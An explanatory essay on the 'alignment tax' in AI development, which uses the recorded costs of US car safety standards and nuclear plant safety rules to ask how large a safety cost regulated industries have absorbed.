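# How large safety costs regulated industries have been made to absorb, and what that says about AI

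## What is an alignment tax, and how is the cost of a safety rule measured?

An alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned artificial intelligence (AI) system instead of an unaligned one. A system is aligned, roughly, when it tries to do what the people responsible for it want. The word "tax" is a metaphor. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum about AI risk, counts developers' time, extra computing and weaker performance as well as financial expense. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

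An alignment tax can range from zero to total. If it is zero, the aligned system works as well as the unaligned one and costs no more, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other extreme, aligning the system destroys everything useful about it, and the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. The truth probably lies somewhere in between, according to LessWrong's entry. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, puts the tax near or below zero, on the view that safe advanced AI looks increasingly unlikely to carry a significant penalty. The rest of the subject matters only if that view is wrong and the tax turns out to be substantial.

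Christiano distinguished between reducing a substantial alignment tax and paying it. Reducing it is mostly technical work, which involves either advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easiest to align or making existing algorithms easier to align. Paying it is largely a matter of policy. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* divides this option into persuading individual developers to bear the cost and arranging coordination that lets a whole group bear it. A newsletter summary posted under Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) describes one branch of AI policy as improving the ability to pay technical taxes.

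Jan Leike, then a leader of safety research at the AI company OpenAI, sorted the costs themselves into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022):

- A performance tax is a loss of ability. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Competitors with fewer restrictions saw wider adoption, though Leike noted that the products differed in other ways too.
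- A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 itself had cost to develop.
- A time-to-deployment tax is delay. Alignment training took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once the company could reuse its data and code.

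Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers. But he attached a condition, saying that companies cannot afford large alignment taxes "if there is no enforcement of universal alignment standards". Car makers, reactor builders, drug companies, aircraft makers and chemical plants have worked under enforced universal standards for decades, and have paid to meet them. If AI companies are to bear an alignment tax through coordination, it therefore helps to know how large a cost coordination has sustained in other industries.

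### Four measures of a safety cost

The measured cost of a safety rule depends heavily on the unit. Analysts can express it as a share of the product's price, a multiple of what the product cost before the rule, a delay, or the number of products that nobody made because of the rule. An invented example shows how much these measures can differ.

Suppose a company plans ten models of gas heater, each priced at $1,000. A new rule requires a burner that shuts itself off when the flame goes out, and a laboratory test of every model before it goes on sale. The old burner cost $20 and the new one costs $60. The test costs $300,000 per model and takes a year, in addition to the year needed to design a heater. Seven of the models will sell 60,000 units each, so the test adds $5 to the cost of each heater. The other three are small heaters for boats that will sell 1,000 units each. The test would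 add $300 to the cost of each of these, so the company drops them.

| Measure | Effect of the heater rule |
|---|---|
| Share of the product's price | $45 on $1,000, or 4.5 percent |
| Multiple of the original cost | The burner costs three times as much |
| Delay | One year, which doubles the time from design to sale |
| Products never made | Three models out of ten |

Every figure in the table is correct, but a supporter of the rule will quote the 4.5 percent and an opponent will quote the tripled burner cost. The multiple is especially likely to mislead because it depends on which cost one treats as the original. Leike gives an example from AI. If the computing needed to align a new system would come to 1 percent of the system's development cost, a tax of 1,000 percent on that computing would raise the computing bill to only 11 percent of that development cost.

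Products never made are the hardest cost to see. The company spends nothing on testing the three boat heaters, so its accounts show no cost for them, and they would have made up less than 1 percent of the heaters sold. But someone who needed one for a cold boat loses the whole benefit of having it.

A separate distinction, between compliance costs and capability penalties, applies to all four measures. A compliance cost is what a firm spends to meet a rule while still selling essentially the same product. A capability penalty is what the product can no longer do, or does less well, because it was made safer. The money spent on the new burner is a compliance cost. If the burner also went out in a strong wind, that would be a capability penalty. The restrictions on DALL·E 2 were also a capability penalty.

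*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) lists the costs that environmental rules can impose and notes which of them official US analyses usually count. These analyses always include equipment and running costs, and sometimes include time spent waiting. They leave out disrupted production, discouraged investment, product substitution and slower innovation, mostly for lack of credible data. Official figures are therefore a fair guide to compliance costs but provide almost no information about products that were never made. The omitted costs may be large. The paper cites economy-wide models from 1990 that put the long-run social cost of regulation 30 to 50 percent above direct compliance spending, though it warns that models of this type may be untestable.

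### The baseline problem

To measure a rule's cost, an analyst has to compare outcomes with the rule to outcomes without it. The analyst must estimate both before the rule takes effect, and afterwards can observe the first but must still estimate the second. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, separates three things that a forecaster does not know: what firms are doing now, what they will do in response to the rule, and what they would have done without it. Better records would settle the first, but no record can show what firms would have done without the rule.

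The attributable cost is the part of a safety cost that exists because of a rule, leaving out what firms had already adopted by choice. If half of all heaters already had the self-closing burner before the rule, the attributable cost in the example falls from $45 per heater to an average of $25. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, describe a similar case, a 2004 rule on toxic emissions from car painting. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected most plants to install expensive equipment to clean their exhaust. Instead, reformulated paint became the main way of complying, and several large manufacturers were already working with their suppliers on cleaner paints, partly because of international initiatives. Harrington and colleagues report that forecasters missed about two million tons of reductions in sulfur dioxide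 from power stations that railroad deregulation and other outside causes would have brought about without the rule.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. One way to recover lost performance is to run a model several times and keep the best answer. Using four runs on a tenth of all tasks adds 30 percent to the computing, because each of those tasks needed one run anyway. Leike counts all four runs and puts the tax at 40 percent.

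### Forecasts and measured costs

Many claims about the cost of safety rules come from forecasts. The main study of how accurate these forecasts are, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), compared regulators' forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, mostly from the EPA and the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

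Total costs of EPA and OSHA rules came in below forecast largely because the rules achieved less than planned. Forecasts of unit cost (the cost per ton of pollution removed, for instance) were often accurate, and the errors ran about equally in both directions. When OSHA set a standard for coke ovens in 1976, the industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because plants did not fully comply. People often cite low totals as evidence that safety costs less than expected, but in cases like this one, society also got less protection.

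Even whether a forecast was too high or too low can depend on the measure. In a hypothetical case from the 1999 version, a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each to cut their daily emissions from 100 units to 25. There turn out to be 200 plants, and each spends $100,000 to cut its daily emissions from 50 units to 25. The forecast cost per plant was double the actual cost, but the forecast total of $20 million was exactly right. The forecast cost per unit of daily emissions removed was a third too low, at $2,666 instead of $4,000.

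Some overestimates reflect real savings, and Harrington and colleagues trace many of these to inventions that forecasters had not allowed for. In 1986, when the EPA first estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, there was no commercial process for making the substitute that most new American car air conditioners would contain from 1991. In a simpler case, farmers were expected to have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle to meet a limit on a toxic chemical in the animals, but they changed their practices and destroyed three. Rules that use prices or tradable permits, which reward firms for finding cheaper methods, were particularly consistent in costing less per unit than forecast.

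Rulemaking procedure also pushes cost forecasts upward. Agencies often have to show that firms can meet a rule with known technology, so they base their estimates on that technology. When they soften a rule late in the process, they don't always revise the estimate. And firms have good reason to protest an estimate that is too low, but little reason to point out one that is too high.

Later work has weakened the finding without reversing it. Morgenstern reviewed 34 comparisons across 24 regulations and found only a slight tendency to overestimate costs, along with a similar tendency to overestimate benefits. In one of his cases, the EPA underestimated the price of compliance credits under a federal mandate to blend renewable fuel into gasoline and diesel. That price, an upper bound on the rule's effect on fuel prices, exceeded the EPA's estimate by as much as 1,400 percent in 2013 and again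 in 2014. Speculation probably accounts for some of the gap.

Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and declined to draw a general conclusion about whether the agency's cost forecasts run too high or too low. They could judge the total cost forecast for only three rules, of which two were probably too high and one was about right. They found that firms complied in ways the agency had not expected under 10 of the 13 rules. The agency had also misjudged the baseline for eight rules and given too little weight to new technology for six.

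Nearly all of this evidence concerns pollution and workplace hazards, and it may not carry over to product safety. Harrington and colleagues mention one car-safety rule that they left out of their sample, which required an extra brake light mounted high at the rear and cost about double the forecast. Car safety is at least well documented, since the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration appears to have the best record of any US federal agency for checking its rules afterwards, according to Randall Lutter in *Regulatory policy* (2013). Costs measured after a rule took effect deserve more weight than forecasts. For a future alignment tax only forecasts exist, and past errors have been too irregular to justify discounting those forecasts by a standard amount.

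### What it means to absorb a cost

An industry has absorbed a safety cost if the cost was paid, the industry kept producing, and the rule stayed in force. This holds whether shareholders paid the cost or customers paid it through higher prices.

Each condition excludes some cases. The coke-oven operators did not absorb the forecast cost of OSHA's standard, because they never spent the money. An industry that stops making the product has avoided the cost, however strict the rule is. The renewable-fuel mandate, at least at its original size, fails the last condition, because when credit prices soared, the EPA announced cuts to the required volumes, and prices fell. The heater company absorbed the cost of its rule on seven models but not on the three boat heaters.

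## How much have car makers been made to spend on safety?

American car regulation provides one of the longest records of what a safety mandate costs. Federal standards have applied to new cars since 1968, and since 1975 the regulator has paid engineers to take cars apart and price the equipment the standards require. In 2019 models, that equipment made up about 9 percent of the average car's price. The rules accounted for about 6 percent of the price, and the rest was for equipment that makers had begun to install before the regulator proposed requiring it.

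### The 1966 act and self-certification

Before 1966, car safety rules came mostly from the states, which often copied the recommendations of the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional association. Road deaths rose from 37,965 in 1956 to 50,894 in 1966, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*. Both houses of Congress unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, though no single disaster had prompted it. Two publications helped bring it about: Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which argued that cars were needlessly dangerous, and a National Academy of Sciences report on accidental injuries. Car makers had their own reason to accept the Act, which gave them a single set of rules by barring states from writing separate ones.

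The act directs the Secretary of Transportation to issue standards that are practicable, meet the need for safety and are "stated in objective terms". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now issues them. The standards also cover imports, so a maker cannot avoid them by building its cars abroad unless countries recognize each other's standards.

Car makers test each model themselves and fix a label to every car certifying that it meets the safety standards. NHTSA later buys a sample from dealers and runs its own tests. If a model fails, the agency can order a recall, and the maker must repair the cars free of charge. Because cars, unlike new drugs, don't need a regulator's approval before they go on sale, the standards add little delay.

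However, NHTSA finds a fault only once people are driving the cars, and recalls don't reach all of them. Between 2013 and 2015, recalls of fewer than 10,000 vehicles reached 67 percent of them, and recalls of more than a million reached only 49 percent. The system also relies on makers to report problems honestly. General Motors withheld information about a faulty ignition switch that could stop air bags from deploying, and later acknowledged that the switch had caused 15 deaths. The largest civil penalty NHTSA could impose was $35 million, but the company paid $900 million in a separate settlement with the Justice Department.

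### What the equipment costs

*Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons, 2024) combines NHTSA's studies of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) into one series covering every model year from 1968 to 2019. Most of the figures come from teardowns, in which contractors take equipment apart into its individual components, weigh each one, identify its material and manufacturing process, and estimate the labor and tooling needed to produce and assemble it. To estimate how much a part adds to a vehicle's price, Simons multiplies this direct cost by 1.51, which covers the maker's fixed costs and the dealer's markup.

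This method assumes that makers and dealers pass the full cost on to buyers. It gives how much prices would rise if both charged their normal margins, so it can't show whether a maker absorbed part of the cost in a bad year. Simons also accounts for equipment getting cheaper as makers produce more of it, and averages each cost over all cars. For example, a $100 device in half of all new cars adds $50 to the average.

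Simons separates attributable from voluntary costs by looking at the last model year before NHTSA formally proposed each standard. The share of cars that already had the equipment counts as voluntary from then on, and any later increase counts as attributable. This is a workable answer to the baseline problem, but it can err in both directions. It overstates a rule's cost if more makers would have adopted the device anyway, and understates it if makers installed the device early because they saw a proposal coming.

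The convention greatly changes the figures for some items. Antilock brakes are the most expensive, at $402 per car in 2019, but only $93 of that is attributable because many cars already had them before the relevant proposal. Frontal air bags cost $365, all of it attributable, although some makers fitted them before any law specifically required them.

Safety equipment linked to the standards added $2,428 (9.2 percent) to the price of the average 2019 car and 239 pounds (7.2 percent) to its weight. Of the $2,428, $1,604 was attributable to the standards. For light trucks, a category that includes vans and SUVs, the equipment added $2,269, or 5.9 percent of the price, of which $1,368 was attributable. The equipment is much the same, and the percentage is lower mainly because the average light truck cost $38,207, compared with $26,385 for the average car.

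| Model year | Attributable cost per car | Voluntary cost per car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | $94 | $258 | $352 |
| 1976 | $327 | $280 | $607 |
| 1980 | $308 | $261 | $570 |
| 1985 | $301 | $250 | $552 |
| 1990 | $559 | $352 | $912 |
| 2000 | $927 | $705 | $1,632 |
| 2010 | $1,424 | $845 | $2,270 |
| 2019 | $1,604 | $824 | $2,428 |

*All figures are in 2019 dollars. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.*

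The total rose almost sevenfold after inflation, but gradually, so makers never had to absorb anything close to the full $1,604 at once. The largest one-year increase in attributable cost after 1968 was $185, in 2008, which is less than 1 percent of the price of a 2019 car.

From 1976 to 1985 the attributable cost fell slightly, from $327 to $301. Makers were getting better at producing equipment they already had to install, and few expensive new requirements took effect. NHTSA wanted to require costly crash protection that works without any action by the occupant, but that rule was in dispute for the whole decade. When it first applied to all new cars, in the 1990 model year, the attributable cost rose from $381 to $559.

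These figures cover compliance costs but not what buyers lost. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, links the original roof-strength standard to the redesign of "true hardtops", cars with no pillar between the front and rear side windows. Simons puts the cost of that standard at $4.46 per car in 2019, which doesn't include any loss to buyers who liked hardtops.

### Benefits, and whether drivers cancel them

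*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that safety equipment cost $1.05 trillion from 1968 to 2019, including the extra fuel needed to carry its weight. It values the benefits at $17.3 trillion. Most of that is the value of avoiding early death and lost quality of life, and $3.7 trillion is economic savings from avoiding costs such as medical care, lost work and damaged property. In 2019 the cost was $38 billion and the benefits were $882 billion, of which $193 billion was economic.

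NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths over the same period, including about 40,000 in 2019. Kahane's older *Cost per life saved by the federal motor vehicle safety standards* calculates a cost of $544,482 per life saved in 2002. NHTSA was evaluating its own standards in all of these studies, but the economic savings for 2019 would have to be overstated fivefold before the equipment failed to pay for itself.

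Laws about drivers also helped save lives. Kahane estimates that safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The Congressional Research Service notes that belts went from saving 800 lives a year to 6,000 after many states let police ticket people for not wearing them. Simons and colleagues did not count the cost of persuading people to buckle up.

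The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the standards had not reduced road deaths. In his account, drivers trade safety against other things they want, such as getting somewhere sooner, so they take more risks when a belt or a padded dashboard makes a crash less harmful. Engineering studies had implied that road deaths would be about 20 percent higher without the mandated devices. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the standards, used it to predict later rates without regulation, and found that the actual rates were about as high. His figures over time suggested that the standards had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

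Peltzman's mechanism is plausible, and later research has found some signs of it, but his claim of a complete offset has held up much less well. In 1981 Leon Robertson, a critic of the paper, used records of fatal crashes to compare cars from before and after the standards. He found fewer occupant deaths in the newer cars and no matching rise in pedestrian deaths. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) found evidence that drivers offset some of the gain, but by much less than the equipment saved. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied state seat belt laws and found no significant sign of the extra deaths among people outside the car that the mechanism should produce.

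Studies of pedestrians and other people outside the car suggest that safety standards kept most of their benefit, even if some drivers responded by taking more risks. These studies are better evidence on this question than the overall death rate or NHTSA's counts of lives saved. Deaths per mile fell by 9 percent from 1956 to 1966 and by 41 percent from 1966 to 1976, but the second decade also brought fuel shortages and a national 55 mph speed limit. NHTSA's counts come from Kahane's model, which starts from the deaths that occurred and calculates how many more there would have been in the same crashes without the equipment. If air bags encouraged reckless driving, the model would count some people who survived the extra crashes as additional lives saved.

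### The fight over passive restraints

The first version of Standard 208, the federal rule on protecting occupants in a crash, required seat belts in all new cars from 1968. Few people wore them, so in 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring passive restraints, which work without the occupant doing anything. The two main kinds were air bags and automatic belts, which stay attached to the door and settle around the occupant when it closes. Air bags did not become compulsory in all new cars and light trucks until September 1998.

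In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), Justice Byron White counted about 60 rulemaking notices in the first part of this history. In 1972 the department required passive protection in all front seats by August 1975. For cars made in the two years before that deadline, makers could instead fit ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the occupants buckled up. Most makers chose the interlock, and the public hated it.

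In 1974 Congress prohibited any standard that required the interlock or allowed makers to comply by using one. It also banned continuous warning buzzers and gave itself a veto over future standards that makers could meet with anything other than belts. The interlock was a capability penalty, because it sometimes kept the car from starting, and it lasted little more than a year. Its cost had little to do with Congress's decision. Requirements for belts and other hardware that cost more but left the car working as before stayed in force.

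The public's reaction to the interlock also damaged the case for air bags, which had none of its inconvenience. The department first moved the deadline to August 1976. William Coleman, the Secretary of Transportation, then reopened the question and suspended the requirement in December 1976. He had found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but expected widespread public resistance, so he proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars. Within months his successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial and issued a new requirement that would begin with large cars in the 1982 model year and cover all cars by 1984. A federal appeals court upheld the rule, and Congress did not veto it.

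Makers need several years to redesign their cars, so a long lead time was reasonable. But it also meant that a presidential election took place before anyone had to comply. In February 1981 the new administration reopened the rule, citing the car industry's financial difficulties, and NHTSA rescinded it later that year.

NHTSA still considered air bags effective, but it justified rescinding the rule by pointing to what car makers planned to install. In 1977 it had expected air bags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40 percent. By 1981 makers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and owners would be able to easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that it could not count on belt use rising significantly, and that the benefit was too uncertain to justify spending about $1 billion. Makers had undermined the case for the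 rule by choosing a weak way to comply with it, detachable belts, which NHTSA had approved at a manufacturer's request.

Insurers, led by State Farm, challenged the rescission. In June 1983 the Supreme Court held that it was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that NHTSA had not given an adequate reason for it. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should have considered requiring air bags instead. Five of them also thought that NHTSA had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, because an occasional user who reconnects an automatic belt stays protected until someone disconnects it again.

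*State Farm* made safety rules harder to repeal, because an agency must now justify dropping a rule with the same kind of reasoning it needs to adopt one. But the decision could not restore the lost time. The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA, which could rescind the rule again if it gave better reasons. NHTSA had already told the lower court that car makers could not practicably comply before September 1985.

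Secretary Elizabeth Dole responded with a compromise in July 1984. Car makers would have to start phasing in automatic protection in September 1986 and put it in all new cars by September 1989. Cars with air bags or other advanced protection earned extra credit during the phase-in. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate laws requiring people to wear seat belts. According to NHTSA, only 12.5 percent of occupants then wore them, and only one state required all motorists to.

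The compromise gave car makers a strong reason to lobby for seat belt laws, which would cost them nothing, and their executives pressed state legislators to pass them. Many states did, but too few of the laws qualified, so the federal requirement took effect and drivers ended up with both belt laws and automatic protection. A Justice Department brief describes the 1984 rule as the product of "nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking, and litigation".

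Makers could still comply by fitting automatic belts instead of air bags. The market favored air bags more than the rule did. Crash ratings and belt campaigns had made buyers more interested in safety by the late 1980s, and Chrysler was advertising air bags as standard equipment. With much of the industry's opposition gone, Congress passed a law in December 1991 requiring air bags in every new car and light truck by September 1998.

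The pair of frontal air bags in a 2019 car cost $365, or 1.4 percent of the car's price. Early versions cost more, but air bags were never ruinously expensive. They were delayed for so long because there were so many points at which someone could stop them. Supporters had to persuade a series of transportation secretaries, courts and Congresses, and keep them persuaded through years of lead time. A recession or an unpopular gadget could give opponents the single success they needed to block air bags each time.

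The delay probably led to fewer deaths than supporters of passive restraints predicted. NHTSA estimated that the restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year in 1977, and 9,000 in a 1980 estimate. The agency later credited frontal air bags with saving 50,457 lives from 1987 to 2017, according to *Prompt Management of Airbag Burn Injuries Leads to Optimized Patient Outcomes*. That averages about 1,600 a year, although it includes early years when few cars had air bags. The forecasts also covered automatic belts and were made when hardly anyone wore a seat belt. Even at 1,600 lives a year, a ten-year delay would mean 16,000 more deaths.

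### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking has reached nearly all new cars without a federal requirement in force. The system applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent crash and the driver has not reacted. In 2016, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, negotiated a pledge by 20 makers to put it in at least 95 percent of their light vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the makers have met the last part of the pledge, which covers vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds.

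The pledge set a low bar. A system qualifies if it cuts the car's speed by 10 mph in either of two braking tests, which start at 12 mph and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do far better, partly because IIHS has introduced harder tests and publishes the results.

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a binding standard for automatic braking, and the agency issued one in May 2024. The standard requires systems that can avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and can detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness. Most makers have until September 2029 to comply. Almost every new car already has some form of automatic braking, so the cost the standard adds will come mainly from making it work better. Buyers can hardly check in a showroom how well it works at 60 mph in the dark, so makers have less commercial reason to improve it on their own.

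The industry has resisted the stricter requirements. In response to petitions, NHTSA corrected some details in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) but denied the other requests. A challenge to the braking standard in a federal appeals court was on hold when the law firm Nelson Mullins described it in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA has also eased a 2025 rule on seat belt reminders after car makers asked for more flexibility, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

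On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed giving most makers until September 2031 to meet the braking standard. The announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency's administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

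## How far did safety rules raise the cost of nuclear power?

The cost of building an American nuclear power plant rose more than fourfold in about eight years, while the cost of car safety equipment grew gradually over half a century. *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a 1986 study by the US Energy Information Administration, reports that reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost about $3,100, both in 1982 dollars and including interest. Safety rules, poor management and high interest rates each caused part of the increase. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of 1978, but the ones they already ran stayed open and met the new rules.

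### Licensing a plant before its design was finished

Unlike a car, a nuclear plant in the 1970s needed a regulator's approval, first to be built and then to run. The regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975 and has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since then. A utility first applied for a construction permit with a preliminary design and a safety analysis. The regulator's staff reviewed these, an independent committee of experts gave its opinion, and a licensing board held a public hearing. Once the utility had the permit, it could start building, and its engineers worked out much of the detailed design during construction. Near the end, the utility applied for an operating license, which meant another review, and opponents could ask for another hearing. Even if the plant was finished, the utility could not run it until the regulator issued this license.

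The rules could change during the years between the two approvals. A new safety requirement imposed on a plant already licensed or under construction is called a backfit. Many new requirements came through regulatory guides, which describe the methods the regulator's staff will accept. The guides were not legally binding, but a utility that wanted to use a different method had to persuade the staff to accept it, which took time. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the energy analyst Charles Komanoff counted 21 guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978.

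Diablo Canyon, a plant with two reactors on the California coast, had one of the most expensive backfits. Pacific Gas and Electric received the plant's first construction permit in 1968, after surveys had found no major active fault nearby. In 1971 two oil-company geologists published a map of a fault a few miles offshore. The US Geological Survey later concluded that this fault could produce a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, and the NRC required the company to show that the plant would survive one. The peak ground acceleration in the design rose from 0.4 g to 0.75 g. Much of the plant was already built. Engineers recalculated the loads on buildings, pipes and equipment, and crews stiffened structures and replaced supports.

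The NRC licensed the first reactor for low-power operation in September 1981. Within days the company discovered that engineers had based some of the new earthquake calculations on drawings of the wrong reactor. The two reactors are mirror images, so the engineers had calculated loads for equipment in the wrong places. The NRC suspended the license, the company rechecked the design, and crews modified more supports. The reactor entered commercial service in May 1985, 17 years after its construction permit. A new requirement caused the first round of rework, and the company's own mistake caused much of the second. Customers and shareholders faced the combined cost.

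A 1970 rule already limited backfits, but it had little effect in these years. It allowed the regulator to order a backfit if it found that the change would add substantial protection that public safety required. The staff seldom made that finding formally. The NRC tightened the rule in 1985, then rewrote it in 1988 after a federal court struck down the 1985 version. The NRC must now normally show that a backfit would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost, though cost doesn't count when a plant needs the backfit to provide adequate protection. By 1988 utilities had finished or abandoned nearly all the plants that this test could have helped during construction.

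### Costs that appeared during construction

The Energy Information Administration studied 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 and compared their costs with the utilities' forecasts. It used overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. Because the study held prices at their 1982 level, a higher overnight cost means a plant took more labor, materials and equipment.

| Construction began | Reactors | Forecast cost per kilowatt | Actual cost per kilowatt | Forecast months | Actual months |
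|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

*Overnight costs in 1982 dollars. Forecasts date from the start of construction. The sample leaves out reactors due after 1986, so the later rows miss the slowest projects.*

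Between the 1966–67 group and the 1974–75 group, the actual cost rose by $1,723 per kilowatt, but the forecast cost rose by only $317. Utilities therefore discovered more than four-fifths of the increase only after they had started building. Regulators who kept changing the requirements could have caused this, but so could poor forecasting by the utilities, as even the earliest group cost twice what its owners had expected.

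Reactors that took longer to build also used more labor and materials. An extra 1 percent of construction time was associated with an extra 1.2 percent of overnight cost, which excludes interest. The agency did not think delay alone caused this. Long projects had more idle workers, worse morale and more rule changes. A slow project was still unfinished when the next requirement arrived, and redoing the work slowed it further.

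In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year, and then required changes to control rooms, instruments, training and emergency plans. About a third of the US fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that the plants under construction at the time of the accident had a median overnight cost (the cost of construction excluding interest) 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

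The accident cannot explain all of that difference, because costs were already rising. Reactors begun in 1968–69 cost 70 percent more than those begun two years earlier, and they were finished, on average, more than a year before the accident. Most of the plants under construction in 1979 had been started later than these, so they would probably have cost more than earlier plants even without the accident.

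### Regulation and its rivals

The Energy Information Administration tried to predict costs from a weighted count of regulations, but the count worked no better than the date construction began. Both rose from year to year, so the count doesn't show how much the rules cost. With other factors held constant, overnight cost rose about 9 percent for each year later that construction began. That figure combines the cost of new rules with any savings from builders' experience, so if experience did lower costs, the rules alone added more than 9 percent a year.

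*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) splits the overnight cost of a plant with a standard Westinghouse reactor into 61 accounts. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987. The reactor design in the accounts stayed the same, so most of the extra money went on designing, checking and organizing the work. In the government database behind these figures, the increase is attributed to a growing number of safety rules, firms' reactions to them, constant redesign, rework and low morale. This fits the history of Diablo Canyon, but the database did not measure how much each cause contributed.

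The same researchers did estimate causes for one part of the plant, the steel and concrete containment building around the reactor. They attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site. That share shouldn't be applied to nuclear plants in general, because the building's direct cost is only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total. The estimate also leaves out other safety costs, such as a redesign that made the steel shell five times as thick, partly so the reactor could cool without an operator's help.

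Management made a large difference. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed their own construction projects built plants for about 35 percent less than those that hired an outside manager. Both groups faced the same federal rules, so the rules alone can't explain the gap, although the utilities that managed their own projects may already have been more capable. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite a survey in which construction workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours. The workers blamed 27 percent of the lost time on missing materials and tools, a problem that has little to do with safety.

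Another common explanation is that most American plants were partly custom-built. Research cited in the same paper found that standardization lowered costs in both the United States and France. But costs still rose as more plants were built for all four of the most widely built American reactor designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Plants with the same reactor could still differ in the buildings, piping and site work around it.

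Interest rates explain only part of the increase in total cost. Financing charges, longer schedules and the rising relative prices of labor and materials during construction together accounted for about a quarter of it, and the rest was overnight cost. Inflation was so high that the real interest rate used in the study was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. Rates rose sharply after that, which raised financing costs for plants that were still unfinished.

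Coal plants are a rough baseline, because the same utilities built them in the same economy. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, nuclear plants due in the 1980s cost more than five times as much after inflation as those completed in 1971, while coal plants cost about three times as much. If nuclear costs had risen only as fast as coal costs, the later nuclear plants would have cost about 40 percent less. The comparison is imperfect because coal plants also had to meet expensive new pollution rules.

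Nuclear projects still ran far over budget after a later reform simplified licensing, so the licensing process may not have been the main problem. In 1989 the NRC created a combined license, which lets a utility settle most safety questions before construction and then run the plant without a second full review. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had a combined license and a standard design that the NRC had already certified, but they cost more than twice the initial estimate of $14 billion. Eash-Gates and colleagues calculated that crews at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assume. The South Carolina utility abandoned its project after spending $9 billion.

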